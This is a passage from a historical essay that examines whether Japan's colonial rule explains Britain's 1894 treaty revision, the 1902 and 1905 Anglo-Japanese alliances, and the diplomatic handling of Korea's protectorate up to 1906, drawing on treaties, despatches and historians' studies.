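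Japan still wanted a new agreement with Britain, and being a colonial power did not make one easy to get. Asonuma Haruna describes the talks in a Japanese-language study of the recovery of tariff autonomy. The ambassador in London, Kato Takaaki, faced opposition from British merchants and manufacturers and feared that the talks would collapse. He and the foreign minister, Komura Jutaro, argued over whether the alliance with Britain or an "equal" treaty should come first. On the British side, Asonuma describes distrust of Japan and a government caught between free trade and a campaign for protective tariffs. In the end, Japan lowered its duties on some British goods in exchange for Britain's promise to keep admitting certain Japanese goods duty-free. The United States had already accepted Japan's tariff autonomy that February.

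### Codes, courts and bargaining

Much of the delay in treaty revision came from the conditions attached to it, as Japan's earlier failures show. In 1887 Inoue Kaoru was close to an agreement under which foreign judges in Japanese courts would hear cases involving foreigners. Critics in Japan, some of them inside the government, thought this as humiliating as the consular courts, and Inoue resigned. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, confined the foreign judges to the highest court. The United States, Germany and Russia signed treaties with him in 1889, but these never took effect. After *The Times* of London published the terms, there was another outcry, and a nationalist threw a bomb at Okuma, who lost a leg.

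In 1889, when Japan had no overseas colonies, three powers were already willing to give up their courts in Japan, but on conditions that the Japanese public would not accept.

Okuma also had a way around the linked most-favoured-nation clauses, which had made it hard to escape the treaties one at a time. In a Japanese study reconsidering the negotiations, Oishi Kazuo finds that Okuma combined separate talks with each power and the threat of denouncing the treaties. The separate talks depended on reading the clause as conditional. If Americans won the right to live inland by accepting Japanese courts, the British could claim the same right only by accepting those courts too. Under the unconditional reading, the British would have received the right without accepting the courts. Britain did not give up the point in principle, since the clause in the 1894 treaty requires each side to extend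 privileges "immediately and unconditionally".

The decisive British concession may have come around 1890. In another study, of the negotiations under Foreign Minister Aoki, Oishi finds that Britain decided to drop its demand for foreign judges. It feared that Germany or another power would exploit a weak and divided Japanese government, and that the first Diet, which was about to meet, would push that government into denouncing the treaties. Aoki soon lost office and the talks stopped, but Britain had made its offer for reasons that had nothing to do with Japanese rule over other peoples.

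In *Japan Comes of Age* (1999), the historian Louis Perez follows the last six months of the treaty talks through Foreign Minister Mutsu Munemitsu's letters, telegrams and secret documents from both governments. He puts Mutsu at the centre of the story and describes him telling the emperor in the summer of 1894 that a "long nightmare" was over. He also describes how the old treaties had harmed Japan, including through discriminatory tariffs that held back its economy. Such sources are good evidence of how the two sides reached terms, but they are less useful for explaining why Britain was ready to agree in 1894 and had not been in 1880, because negotiators seldom write down what they all already assume.

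Michael Auslin, in *Negotiating with Imperialism*, makes a related argument about the first fifteen years of the treaties. He rejects the view that the shogun's government was incompetent at diplomacy and describes how its officials used negotiation to defend Japan's interests. The historian Warren Cohen wrote that the book left no excuse for seeing the Japanese as "passive victims" of the treaties. Auslin's account shows that Japanese officials could bargain well from a weak position, but it ends in 1872 and so does not explain why Britain consented two decades later.

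British trade interests were divided. Many British merchants in the ports wanted to keep their own courts. Exporters in Britain had more to gain from access to the interior, and the protocol protected their main goods from high duties. They also had something to lose if the talks failed, because in 1893 opposition members of the Diet had demanded that the government strictly enforce the old treaties, which would have kept foreign traders inside the ports.

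Legal reform and bargaining are difficult to separate. Reform gave Britain reason to expect that Japanese courts would treat its subjects tolerably, while Japan's threat to denounce the treaties made refusal risky. A country with the same legal codes but no means of pressure might have waited longer for equality. Kimura Tokio, in a Japanese history of treaty revision, credits the national unity and strength that came with modernisation, and changes in Asia that happened to favour Japan.

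### Lord Kimberley's remark

Writers often support the case for legal reform with a remark attributed to Kimberley, that the treaty did far more for Japan than the defeat of China's great armies. They usually report that he said it to Aoki at the signing.

The remark is not in the treaty, the protocol or the notes that Kimberley and Aoki exchanged on the colonies. If Kimberley made it in conversation, the evidence would have to be a report by someone who was there. If that person was Aoki, he would have been describing his own diplomatic success. Without such a report, it is safer to treat the words as attributed to Kimberley than to quote them as his.

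On 16 July Japan had not yet defeated any Chinese army, so Kimberley would have been comparing the treaty with a victory that Japan might win. Even if he said exactly these words, he was praising the treaty to the man who had just signed it with him. He was not explaining why Britain had agreed to it, or calling Japan a great power.

### Expansion before the treaty, and the approach of war

Britain may still have been responding to Japan's earlier expansion, such as the Taiwan expedition of 1874 and the Korean treaty of 1876. But Oishi attributes the British decision of about 1890 to rivalry with Germany and fear that Japan would denounce its treaty with Britain.

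Mutsu's own account poses a harder problem for this view. He wrote *Kenkenroku*, his memoir of the war with China, in 1895, and part of it covers the treaty. On 13 July, Aoki telegraphed that he expected to sign the next day. Mutsu recalls that only two days before this news reached him, he had told Otori Keisuke, the minister in Korea, to take decisive action, using any pretext he liked.

The crisis in Korea then almost stopped the signing. Kimberley had heard that Otori was demanding the dismissal of a British naval instructor employed by the Korean government, and he would not sign without an explanation. Mutsu telegraphed a denial, and Kimberley signed on 16 July.

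Even before the crisis began, Mutsu also saw treaty revision and war partly as alternative answers to unrest at home. In March 1894 he wrote to Aoki that the government had to do something that would astonish the public if it was to calm that unrest. It could not start a war without a reason, he wrote, so treaty revision was the only choice.

Britain and Japan signed the treaty nine days before the fighting began, but Japan already had thousands of troops in Korea, so the timing does not make the treaty independent of the war. However, formal talks in London had opened in April, before the Korean crisis, and Britain was trying to prevent the war. Both facts count against the idea that Britain signed to reward a coming conquest. *The International Environment at the Time of the Sino-Japanese War* covers Britain's plans for a joint intervention by the powers and its protest to Japan.

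Few people expected Japan to beat China in 1894. Skřivan and Skřivan (2016) cite a *New York Times* headline of 13 August 1894, "China's Defeat Impossible", and quote one observer who called the Chinese naval base at Weihaiwei impregnable. The historian Yu Suzuki points out that China had deliberately rebuilt its influence in East Asia by the 1880s. So a British government trying to back the likely winner would not obviously have chosen Japan.

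There is better evidence that the treaty helped Japan to fight. Yu Suzuki writes that it removed the "biggest thorn" in relations between Britain and Japan, and he counts it among the reasons Britain stayed neutral. On the first day of fighting, the Japanese navy sank the *Kowshing*, a British-owned ship carrying Chinese troops. Britain still exchanged ratifications of the treaty on 25 August. The next day, according to a text in the papers of the U.S. Department of State, Korea signed an agreement to help Japanese troops move and find provisions. In this sequence, equal treatment made conquest easier, whereas on the view that colonies were a qualification for equal treatment, conquest should have come first.

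### Carrying out the revision after 1895

Britain's signature did not bind the other powers. If they had kept their courts in Japan, the country would have had one set of rules for Britons and another for other foreigners. Most of them signed during or after the war, and Japan's victory may have made them more willing to sign.

The American treaty shows how closely treaty revision and the war overlapped. GovInfo's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan* dates it to 22 November 1894, the day after Japanese troops took Port Arthur, a Chinese naval base. The troops killed large numbers of prisoners and civilians there. Newspaper reports of the killings put revision at risk by making some American senators reluctant to approve the treaty, but the Senate approved it early in 1895.

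Russia, Germany and France forced Japan in 1895 to return the Liaodong Peninsula, which it had just won from China, but they agreed around the same time to accept Japanese judges. Russia signed in June 1895, and Germany and France in 1896.

Japan's victories over China impressed some foreign observers. *The Anglo Japanese Treaty*, an American newspaper article from the war, mentions the treaty together with these victories. It predicts that other countries will follow Britain and that Japan will soon meet the West on terms of "perfect independence and equality". Japan had made the treaty public only on 27 August, so many readers would have learned of it and the victories at about the same time, and could understandably have thought that one had led to the other.

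Other governments were under pressure to follow Britain even without the war. Britain had been the main obstacle to treaty revision, and its subjects were about to gain the right to live and trade inland, which other countries' merchants would also want. A Japanese defeat might well have encouraged some governments to delay, and the order of signatures doesn't rule that out.

### Which kind of equality the dates settle

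The strongest evidence about legal equality comes from 1894. Britain agreed that year to end its courts in Japan, before Japan had an overseas colony, and the same agreement set the date when Japan could regain control of its tariff. Victory over China may have led the other powers to follow sooner, but Japan would have had that victory even if it had left Taiwan to China, so any such effect came from military success rather than from holding a colony.

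The treaty of 1894 did not change Japan's diplomatic rank. Aoki signed it as a minister, the rank that lesser states exchanged. Kato signed its replacement in 1911 as an ambassador, according to the text kept by the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry. Something else had raised Japan's rank in between.

The treaty also did not secure equal treatment for Japanese people abroad. Article XIX left out India, Canada, the Australian colonies, New Zealand and several other British possessions unless they chose to join, including places where Japanese labourers might want to settle. Nor did Britain promise Japan military help or a say in the affairs of other countries. Japan got a promise of military help in the alliance of 1902, after it had ruled Taiwan for seven years.

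## Why Britain signed the 1902 alliance

On 30 January 1902, Britain promised to fight beside Japan in certain wars. Japan had by then ruled Taiwan for nearly seven years, so colonial rule could have helped it win the alliance, although the dates rule out a similar role in the abolition of the consular courts. But British ministers argued about the alliance in private for months, mainly over battleships, money, Russia and India. They wanted the Japanese navy to help hold back Russia and France in East Asia, and in return they accepted wording on Korea that made some of them uneasy.

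### What each side promised

The treaty has a preamble and six short articles. In the preamble, the two governments said they wanted to keep the peace in the "Extreme East", maintain the independence and territory of China and Korea, and secure equal opportunities in both countries for every nation's trade.

In Article I, Britain and Japan denied having aggressive aims in China or Korea but recognised each other's special interests there. Britain's were mainly in China. Japan had interests in China too, and was interested "in a peculiar degree" in Korea. The article allowed either government to take indispensable measures to protect those interests if another power threatened them or if disturbances endangered its own subjects. Japan could therefore cite either a Russian landing or a riot against Japanese shopkeepers in Seoul as grounds for intervening in Korea, which was not a party to the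 agreement.

Articles II and III set out when each ally had to fight. If either went to war with one power to defend these interests, the other would stay neutral and try to keep other powers from joining the war. If a second power joined the enemy, the neutral ally had to enter the war, and the allies would make peace together. For example, if Japan fought Russia over Korea, Britain would stay out. But if France, Russia's ally since the 1890s, joined in, Britain would have to fight both.

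The remaining articles barred either ally from making a separate arrangement that harmed these interests without consulting the other, and required both to communicate "fully and frankly" when the interests were in danger. The treaty would last five years, and after that either side could end it with a year's notice.

Every promise bound both sides, unlike many of those in the treaties of the 1850s. Britain comes first in the British text, His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Japan relative to China and Corea* (1902), while Japan comes first in the Japanese government's text, "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Alliance of 1902*. This was a routine courtesy between sovereign states, so it is only slight evidence of special regard. (The database's text also has "either" for "neither" in Article IV, which turns the ban on separate arrangements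 into a permission.)

Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Hayashi Tadasu, the Japanese minister in London, signed the alliance. In a despatch of the same day, Lansdowne explained that the duty to help could arise only when the ally's quarrel was not "of his own seeking". But Article III requires only that the ally be defending its interests, which a government that goes to war nearly always believes it is doing.

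### The siege of the legations and the search for an ally

Lansdowne attributed the alliance to events in China over the previous two years. In his despatch, copied to New Zealand (Chamberlain and Lansdowne, 1902), he wrote that the British and Japanese governments had stayed in close touch during that time and found that their policies were "identical".

In the summer of 1900 the Boxers, a Chinese movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing. Much of Britain's army was in South Africa fighting the Boers, while Japan could land a division within weeks. The British government asked Japan to send more men and offered £1 million towards the cost. About 20,000 soldiers marched from Tianjin to Beijing that August. Between 8,000 and 10,000 of them were Japanese, and about 3,000 served Britain, many of them Indian.

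Japan also asked for little when the powers settled their claims against China. A. M. Pooley, in his introduction to *The Secret Memoirs of Count Tadasu Hayashi* (1915), attributes this restraint largely to Hayashi, who hoped it would reassure the British and prepare the way for joint action later. If Pooley is right, Hayashi sought British confidence by showing that Japan would not grab territory, which is nearly the opposite of presenting colonies as proof of great-power status.

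Russia had meanwhile occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and was pressing China to accept its position there. Britain first looked to Germany for help. The two had agreed in October 1900 to uphold China's territory, but on 15 March 1901 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament that Germany was indifferent to Manchuria's fate. Britain and Japan then encouraged China to refuse the Russian terms, and Russia had dropped them by April, but many British officials expected it to try again (Sugawara, 2014, *A Matter of Imperial Defence*).

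### The naval balance

Francis Bertie, an official at the Foreign Office, argued in two memoranda for an agreement with Japan. In June 1901 he proposed that Britain and Japan help each other to resist foreign powers in Korea and the Yangtze region of China. In July, with the Boer War already straining the budget, he added that naval cooperation would let Britain maintain its position without spending more.

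Lord Selborne, who headed the Admiralty, used ship numbers to argue for the alliance on 4 September. Britain kept four battleships in Eastern waters, and he expected Russia and France to have nine there between them by the following year. Together, Britain and Japan would have eleven, and more cruisers than Russia and France.

Selborne thought the decisive battles of a war with France and Russia would be fought in the English Channel and the Mediterranean. Every battleship Britain sent to China would be missing from those battles, yet he did not think Britain could accept the loss of its China trade, Hong Kong or Singapore. An alliance would let the Royal Navy concentrate at home and still have a superior force in the East.

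Battleship counts are a crude measure of naval power because they ignore differences in age, speed and training, and the Admiralty seems to have thought less of the French and Russian fleets than the totals suggest. John Chapman, in Nish and Chapman's *On the Periphery of the Russo-Japanese War* (2004), finds that Selborne's support for the alliance also depended on a close working relationship with Theodore Roosevelt's administration. But the naval balance clearly mattered to both governments. In secret notes accompanying the treaty, they agreed to let each other's warships use their docks and coal, and each promised to try to keep a larger fleet available in the East than any third power had.

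### The negotiation over Korea and India

Hayashi first sounded out Lansdowne in April 1901, but Lansdowne showed little interest. Fujii, in *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance Negotiation and the Japanese Government, 1901−1902*, dates the change in British policy to mid-June, around the time the powers settled the indemnity China would pay them for the Boxer crisis. At the end of July, Lansdowne told Hayashi he was ready to discuss terms.

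Both governments were still considering an agreement with Russia instead. Tokyo made a proposal after Komura Jutaro became foreign minister in September, and Lansdowne began bargaining seriously with Japan after his own approach to Russia failed that autumn. On 5 November he circulated a draft to the Cabinet, which already committed Britain to stay neutral if Japan fought one enemy and to help if it fought two.

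Japan was not committed to Britain either. In an account of the last five months of talks in *Anglo-Japanese alliance* (Nish, Steeds and Hotta-Lister), Ian Nish rejects the idea that this was a "natural alliance". He finds pockets of opposition in both countries and connects the Japanese opposition with Ito Hirobumi.

Ito, who had been prime minister four times, arrived in St Petersburg at the end of November, while Hayashi was bargaining in London. Ito hoped that Russia would leave Korea to Japan if Japan accepted Russia's position in Manchuria. An earlier Japanese approach had lapsed because the Russians, as Nish (1966) puts it, did not see why establishing themselves in Manchuria should require concessions in Korea. Russia's offer to Ito was also too small. Fujii finds misunderstandings by both Ito and the prime minister, Katsura Taro, and writes that Tokyo had broken off the Russian talks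 by 23 December. By then Japan's elder statesmen had approved the British alliance, although Ito had advised waiting.

In Britain, the fullest objection to the alliance came from Arthur Balfour, the leader of the House of Commons, who succeeded Salisbury as prime minister later in 1902. Balfour had told a colleague that Britain was for the moment "only a third-rate power" because its interests were so spread out, and he did not defend its old policy of avoiding alliances. But he wanted an alliance with Germany, and he explained why to Lansdowne on 12 December 1901.

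Balfour first warned that Britain might end up fighting France and Russia all over the world because of "some obscure Russian-Japanese quarrel in Corea". An alliance with Germany could lead to war with the same two enemies, but Germany, Austria and Italy would then be on Britain's side. He thought British interests in East Asia were important but not vital, whereas India was the empire's weakest spot. He argued that any war with Russia would mean a Russian invasion of India, where a treaty confined to East Asia would be no use.

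Lansdowne saw the narrow scope as an advantage, because Britain would have to fight on fewer occasions. He also asked whether Britain would let France and Russia wipe Japan out. If it would not, he wrote, it might as well tell Japan so beforehand and "get what we can out of the bargain". This was a good argument only if Britain would have rescued Japan anyway, because if it might have stood aside, the alliance gave up that option.

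Germany's terms ended this disagreement before the Cabinet had settled it on its merits. Germany wanted Britain to join its existing alliance with Austria and Italy, and on 19 December its ambassador told Lansdowne that it was a case of "the whole or none". With no German agreement on offer, Balfour stopped pressing for one. Hayashi, however, later attributed Germany's exclusion to Japanese objections. According to a summary of his diary in The Spectator (1913), he also recalled a German proposal in 1901 for a three-way alliance. British papers of the time suggest that Germany's terms for Britain were the larger obstacle.

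On the day of the German refusal, many ministers still wanted Japan to accept obligations in India and Siam (now Thailand), and the chancellor of the exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, doubted that the benefits would justify the cost. Japan would not promise to fight for India, and it wanted Britain to acknowledge that Japan's interests in Korea outweighed those of other powers. Salisbury, the prime minister, objected in January that Britain might have to go to war over something Japan had done against British advice.

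According to Sugawara, Lansdowne looked for wording that would satisfy the Japanese on Korea without making the article look "too one sided". The resulting article referred to Japan's "peculiar" interest in Korea and to Britain's interests in China. The treaty left out both the clause on India that Britain had wanted and an explicit free hand for Japan in Korea. Balfour accepted the draft on 21 January, nine days before the signing.

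### Whether ministers cited Taiwan

If colonies had qualified Japan for the alliance, British ministers would probably have mentioned them. The treaty's omission of Taiwan means little by itself, because the treaty was meant to cover interests in China and Korea and does not name Hong Kong either.

Lansdowne's despatch leaves out Japan's colonial rule, and that omission is stronger evidence. He was justifying an unusual alliance to readers who would include members of Parliament, so he had reason to mention anything that made Japan look like a respectable partner, including that it now governed a colony much as Britain did. He wrote instead about Japan's conduct in the Boxer crisis, the agreement between the two governments' policies and the defensive nature of the treaty. Balfour, defending the alliance in the Commons on 13 February, told members that the reasons lay in the "broad facts"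 of British interests in the Far East.

Bertie and Selborne based their private arguments on ships and money. In his letter of 12 December, Balfour used civilization as an argument against Japan. He wrote that fighting for Germany, Austria and Italy would mean fighting for civilization as well as for British interests, to a greater extent than fighting for Japan would. He added that none of his colleagues thought the Japanese more reliable than European governments. Japan's seven years of rule in Taiwan had evidently not persuaded Balfour to class it with the European powers, but he accepted the draft treaty less than six weeks later.

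Colonial rule may still have improved Britain's general opinion of Japan without anyone recording it. History Today's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Alliance* describes British respect for Japan in these years as an orderly, efficient and reliable nation, and connects Japan's rise with westernisation and industry. Reports on Taiwan might have given readers the same impression, but a simpler explanation is the conduct of Japanese troops on the road to Beijing, which British officers saw for themselves.

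### Where Japan's naval strength came from

Selborne's argument depended on Japan having a modern fleet, much of which it had paid for with Chinese money. This is the best reason to think conquest helped Japan get the alliance.

The money came from the Treaty of Shimonoseki, which ended Japan's war with China on 17 April 1895. China recognised Korea's independence, ceded Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores Islands and the Liaodong Peninsula to Japan, opened more ports to trade and promised to pay 200 million taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams). When Russia, Germany and France made Japan hand back Liaodong, China paid another 30 million taels for its return.

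Together these payments were worth about 360 million yen. That was more than three times the Japanese government's revenue in 1893, the last full year before the war, and more than four times its spending that year. China borrowed most of the money in Europe and paid Japan in London in pounds. Japan put about 139 million yen, or 38 per cent, into expanding the navy and set aside another 30 million to replace warships and torpedo boats. It put about 57 million into expanding the army.

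By the spring of 1902 Japan had six modern battleships, all built in British yards. It had ordered two before the war with China and four under the expansion programme that followed. Without the indemnity from China, Japan would probably have had fewer ships or got them later, and an ally with two modern battleships would not have given Britain the superiority Selborne wanted.

However, Japan received the indemnity for winning the war, and would have had the same claim to it if it had left Taiwan to China. In 1902 Taiwan's government still depended on a yearly subsidy from Tokyo. In these years Japan's treasury gained more from returning Liaodong, for which it received 30 million taels, than from keeping Taiwan.

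Taiwan and the Pescadores lie near the sea route between Hong Kong and Japan, so they might still have been valuable as bases. But a damaged British battleship would need a large dry dock, and Japan's were in its home islands. Taiwan also needed defending. Nish writes that when the Japanese cabinet planned for war with Russia at the end of 1903, it worried that a European state might use the crisis to move into Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan.

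Japan's military strength explains much of Britain's decision, and Japan had acquired some of that strength by force. But the evidence does not show that having colonies made Japan strong enough to be a worthwhile ally.

### Korea as a term of the bargain

Korea had a much more direct part in the alliance than Taiwan. In a single article of the agreement, each government recognised the other's interests in a third country. This is what one would expect if powers treated colonies, or places they hoped to control, as things to exchange.

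The exchange was uneven. Britain had little trade and few subjects in Korea, so it gave up almost nothing of its own there. But it accepted the risk Salisbury and Balfour had described, that a Japanese decision about Korea could lead to a British war with France and Russia. In return it got a partner in China and some relief for its navy. Japan in turn risked having to fight two European powers over British interests in China.

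Korea was not yet a Japanese colony in 1902, and both governments declared an interest in its independence in the treaty. This declaration may have had some force, since it gave Britain grounds to object if Japan took the country and reassured other powers that the alliance was defensive. But Article I allowed Japan to intervene in Korea to deal with disturbances, and the neutrality clause made it safer for Japan to fight Russia for control there. When the allies renewed the treaty in 1905, they dropped the reference to Korean independence.

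Britain wanted the alliance because of Russia and the naval balance, and its recognition of Japan's interests in Korea was part of what it gave in return. The alliance therefore doesn't show that ruling Korea earned Japan an ally. As with the treaty of 1894, better treatment from Britain made a later conquest easier. Neither signatory had to consider the harm to Koreans, because no Korean was present to refuse the terms.

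A claim to a weaker neighbour would not necessarily have been enough for another country to make the same deal. Britain needed Japanese ships and found wording that Tokyo could sign, while Russia did not need them and would not concede Korea to Ito on terms that Tokyo could accept.

### How much the alliance meant

The historian J. D. Hargreaves argues in *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance 1902-1952* that the alliance was an expedient for a British government that was isolated in Europe and wanted to protect its interests in the Far East while keeping its freedom of action elsewhere. Two weeks after the signing, the MP Henry Norman pointed out two novelties in the Commons. Britain had admitted that it needed a military alliance in peacetime, and a European power had made such an alliance with an Asian one. Hargreaves accepts both observations but thinks historians have given them too much weight.

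Much of the evidence from 1901 supports him. The Cabinet chose a five-year treaty limited to one region, and one of its leading members would have preferred an alliance with Germany. Japan's diplomatic rank did not change. Hayashi signed as a minister, and Britain raised its Tokyo legation to an embassy only after Japan had fought Russia. An alliance made for expediency is weak evidence that the British had come to see the Japanese as equals.

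*Anglo-Japanese Alliance, 1902-1922*, an essay collection edited by Phillips O'Brien, calls the treaty an important diplomatic, strategic and cultural milestone. That judgment is easier to defend for Japan than for Britain. Forty-four years after the Harris treaty, Britain, which had once insisted on its own courts in Japan, was promising to send its navy to Japan's aid. Japanese readers could see the change regardless of what Balfour had written in private, and other governments now had to allow for the British fleet when they dealt with Japan.

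David Steeds judges the alliance by its results and counts all three versions (1902, 1905 and 1911) among history's successful alliances. The first was soon tested, when Japan and Russia moved towards war at the end of 1903. China considered joining Japan's side, but Britain urged it to stay neutral, partly because Chinese participation might bring in France and so oblige Britain to fight. France stayed out, and Britain never had to send help. The alliance had given Japan the chance to fight Russia alone, though Nish and Chapman record that the British government was far from confident that Japan would win.

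## Korea's loss of independence and Japan's recognition, 1905–1911

Within six weeks in the summer of 1905, the United States, Britain and Russia all accepted that Japan would control Korea. In November Japan took over Korea's foreign relations, the Americans closed their legation in Seoul, and Britain appointed its first ambassador to Tokyo. This period fits the idea that Japan rose by ruling its neighbours better than any other, but Japan had also just beaten Russia, and that victory could explain both why other governments raised Japan's rank and why they accepted its control of Korea.

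### Korea's neutrality and the war

Russia and Japan went to war in February 1904, largely over Korea and Manchuria. In January, Korea's emperor, Gojong (also known as Gwangmu), had declared his country neutral in a statement sent through the Chinese port of Chefoo with a French consul's help. Britain, Germany, France and Italy sent supportive replies (Kim, *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905*), but Japan landed troops anyway. In a protocol of 23 February, Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and obtained the right to keep soldiers there.

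Kim defends Gojong against historians who blame him for losing his country, and so presents Gojong's diplomacy as more consistent than others might. But the letters and telegrams Kim cites show what Korea asked for and what answers it got.

Japanese forces took Port Arthur in January 1905, defeated the Russian army at Mukden in March and destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima in May. By then Japanese troops had been in Korea for more than a year, and Japan controlled Korea's telegraph office.

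### The Taft–Katsura conversation

William Howard Taft, the American secretary of war, stopped in Tokyo in July 1905 on his way to the Philippines, then an American colony. On 27 July he had a long private talk with the prime minister, Katsura Taro. Taft mentioned that friends of Russia in America were predicting a Japanese attack on the Philippines. Katsura assured him that Japan had no "aggressive designs whatever" on the islands.

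Katsura then turned to Korea, which he called the direct cause of the war. He argued that if left to itself, Korea would go back to making careless agreements with other powers and Japan would have to fight again. Taft replied that, in his personal opinion, Japanese "suzerainty over Korea" was "the logical result of the present war". By suzerainty he meant that Korea would make no foreign treaties without Japan's consent. He thought President Theodore Roosevelt would agree but had no authority to promise it, according to *The Taft-Katsura Agreement* (1905) in "The World and Japan" Database. The encyclopedia article *Taft-Katsura Memorandum* reports that Roosevelt soon told Taft the conversation had been "absolutely correct in every respect".

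The historian Tyler Dennett made the memorandum public in 1924 and called it a secret pact, in an article reproduced in ICAS's *The Taft-Katsura Agreed Memorandum* (1905). Kim likewise describes it as a trade of Korea for the Philippines. The historian Raymond Esthus later argued that Taft and Katsura had only exchanged views.

Roosevelt's papers support Esthus's view. In January 1905 Roosevelt wrote that the United States could not possibly interfere for the Koreans against Japan, because they "could not strike one blow in their own defense". He had therefore given up on Korea six months before Katsura said anything about the Philippines. The United States received a useful assurance about its own colony, but it probably would have let Japan have Korea without one.

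### The renewed British alliance

In their 1902 alliance, Britain and Japan declared that they recognised "the independence of China and of Corea". They signed a new alliance on 12 August 1905, while Japanese and Russian delegates were negotiating peace at Portsmouth, New Hampshire. The *Agreement of Alliance of 1905* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1905) still promises in its preamble to preserve China's independence but leaves out Korea's. In Article III, Britain accepted that Japan could impose whatever "guidance, control, and protection" it thought its interests in Korea required.

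The only limit in Article III was that Japan's measures must not conflict with equal opportunities for the commerce and industry of all nations. A British merchant could complain under the article if Japan shut him out of the Korean market, but it gave Koreans no grounds for any complaint.

In Article IV, Japan recognised Britain's right to take whatever measures it found necessary near the Indian frontier to protect its "Indian possessions". The Spectator, describing the treaty on 30 September, put the two articles side by side and said Japan had "similarly" recognised Britain's free hand. Arthur Balfour, by now prime minister, had objected in 1901 that an alliance confined to East Asia would do nothing for India. The new alliance covered India and obliged each ally to fight if even one power attacked the other's territory or special interests in either region.

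| | 1902 | 1905 | 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Both allies recognise its independence, and Japan's "peculiar" interest in it | Britain recognises Japan's right to control it | No mention |
| India | No mention | Alliance covers it, and Japan recognises Britain's right to act near its frontier | Alliance covers it, but the article on the frontier is gone |
| When an ally must fight | When a second power joins the enemy | When one power attacks without provocation | The same, but not against a power with which the ally has a general arbitration treaty |
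| Rank of Japan's signatory | Minister | Minister | Ambassador |

This is the clearest case of powers treating colonies as things to exchange. In neighbouring articles of one treaty, each government accepted the other's control over people who had no part in the talks. David Steeds, in the papers by Nish and colleagues, writes that the treaty was meant to deter Russia from taking revenge on Japan in East Asia or on British India in Central Asia, and that it succeeded. Japan never had to send an army to India, and the treaty mattered less once Britain and Russia settled their disputes in Asia in 1907.

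### The Portsmouth treaty

In an 1898 agreement, reprinted in the *Directory and Chronicle 1903* (1903), Russia and Japan both recognised Korea's "entire independence". On 5 September 1905, Russia acknowledged Japan's "paramount political, military and economical interests" in Korea and promised not to obstruct Japanese "guidance, protection and control" (Article 2, *Russo-Japanese Peace Treaty (Treaty of Portsmouth)* (1905), "The World and Japan" Database). Britain had signed an agreement with almost the same wording 24 days earlier.

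Russia also handed over southern Sakhalin and, subject to China's consent, its lease of Port Arthur, at the tip of the Liaodong Peninsula. Other powers had made Japan give the peninsula back in 1895, but none made it leave this time.

Japan had won the war with Russia, but its diplomats still held a lower rank than Russia's. The preamble to the peace treaty, in the text kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute, names Japan's representative in Washington, Takahira Kogoro, as a minister and his Russian counterpart, Baron Rosen, as an ambassador. Hayashi Tadasu had also signed the new alliance with Britain as a minister. Britain, the United States and Russia all accepted Japan's dominance in Korea before its envoys held the rank of ambassador.

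### The protectorate

Japan's leaders had wanted a protectorate since at least the spring of 1905, but established one only after these three governments had given way. The cabinet settled the plan for the treaty on 27 October, according to *Japan–Korea Treaty of 1905*, an online encyclopedia article. Ito Hirobumi, the elder statesman who had once tried to make a deal with Russia, went to Seoul to get Korean signatures.

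The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the Governments of Japan and Korea* (1905), dated 17 November, gave Japan "control and direction" of Korea's external relations. Korea could make international agreements only through the Japanese government. A Japanese resident-general would live in Seoul, with the right to see the emperor in private. Japan promised to maintain the "welfare and dignity" of Korea's imperial house. The arrangement was to last until Korea had "attained national strength", but the text set no date for this and did not say who would judge it.

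Edwin Morgan, the American minister in Seoul, reported that Japanese gendarmes and police had surrounded the building during the talks and that the Korean ministers could not be considered entirely "free agents". Kim writes that the Japanese seized the Korean foreign minister's seal and stamped the document with it.

Under the law of the time, a state could impose a treaty on a defeated enemy, but a treaty obtained by threatening the negotiators personally was invalid. The French lawyer Francis Rey argued on these grounds in 1906 that the protectorate treaty was void. Japanese and Korean scholars still dispute the question, so Kim's claim that scholars of international law now universally agree with Rey is too strong. Foreign governments accepted the treaty in 1905 without waiting for the question to be settled.

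Japan sent those governments a declaration explaining the protectorate. It said that Korea's "unwise and improvident action" abroad had caused repeated trouble, and that Japan was acting for "her own safety and repose". Japan promised to respect the powers' treaties with Korea and their commercial interests there, and to promote the well-being of Koreans. But the declaration did not mention Japan's ten years in Taiwan or claim that Japan had proved its fitness to rule others. If Japanese leaders had thought that foreign governments awarded rank for good colonial rule, this would have been a natural place to mention their record in Taiwan.

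### The legations in Seoul and Tokyo

The United States, which in 1882 had become the first Western country to sign a treaty with Korea, was also the first to leave. On 25 November 1905 Root (1905), in *The Secretary of State to the Diplomatic Officers of the United States*, told American diplomats that Washington had withdrawn its legation and would deal with Korean matters through the Japanese foreign office. Morgan closed the building three days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *A Guide to the United States' History of Recognition*. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram received from the Japanese Minister for Foreign Affairs* records that the minister thanked the Americans for "promptly taking the initiative". Kim writes that other foreign diplomats in Seoul compared the Americans to rats leaving a wreck.

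On 12 December 1905 the Japanese chargé in Washington announced the withdrawal of Korea's legation there (Hioki (1905), in *The Japanese Chargé to the Secretary of State*). Japan closed its legation in Seoul on 1 February 1906 and opened the residency-general. Foreign consuls then took their local business to the residency-general instead of the Korean government (Wilson (1906), in *Chargé Wilson to the Secretary of State*).

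Meanwhile Japan's diplomatic rank rose. Sir Claude MacDonald, the British minister in Tokyo, became ambassador in November 1905. The other great powers also opened embassies in Tokyo, and Japan's legations in London, Washington, Paris, Berlin, Vienna, Rome and St Petersburg became embassies (Adam Matthew Publications, *Foreign Office Files for Japan and the Far East*). The Washington legation became an embassy in 1906 at Roosevelt's suggestion, according to the DC Preservation League's *Japanese Embassy*. Roosevelt wanted Luke Wright, then governor-general of the Philippines, for the Tokyo post (Roosevelt, 1906, *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Luke E. Wright*). By the end of that year Wright was writing to Washington about "Affairs in Korea" from the new American embassy in Tokyo.

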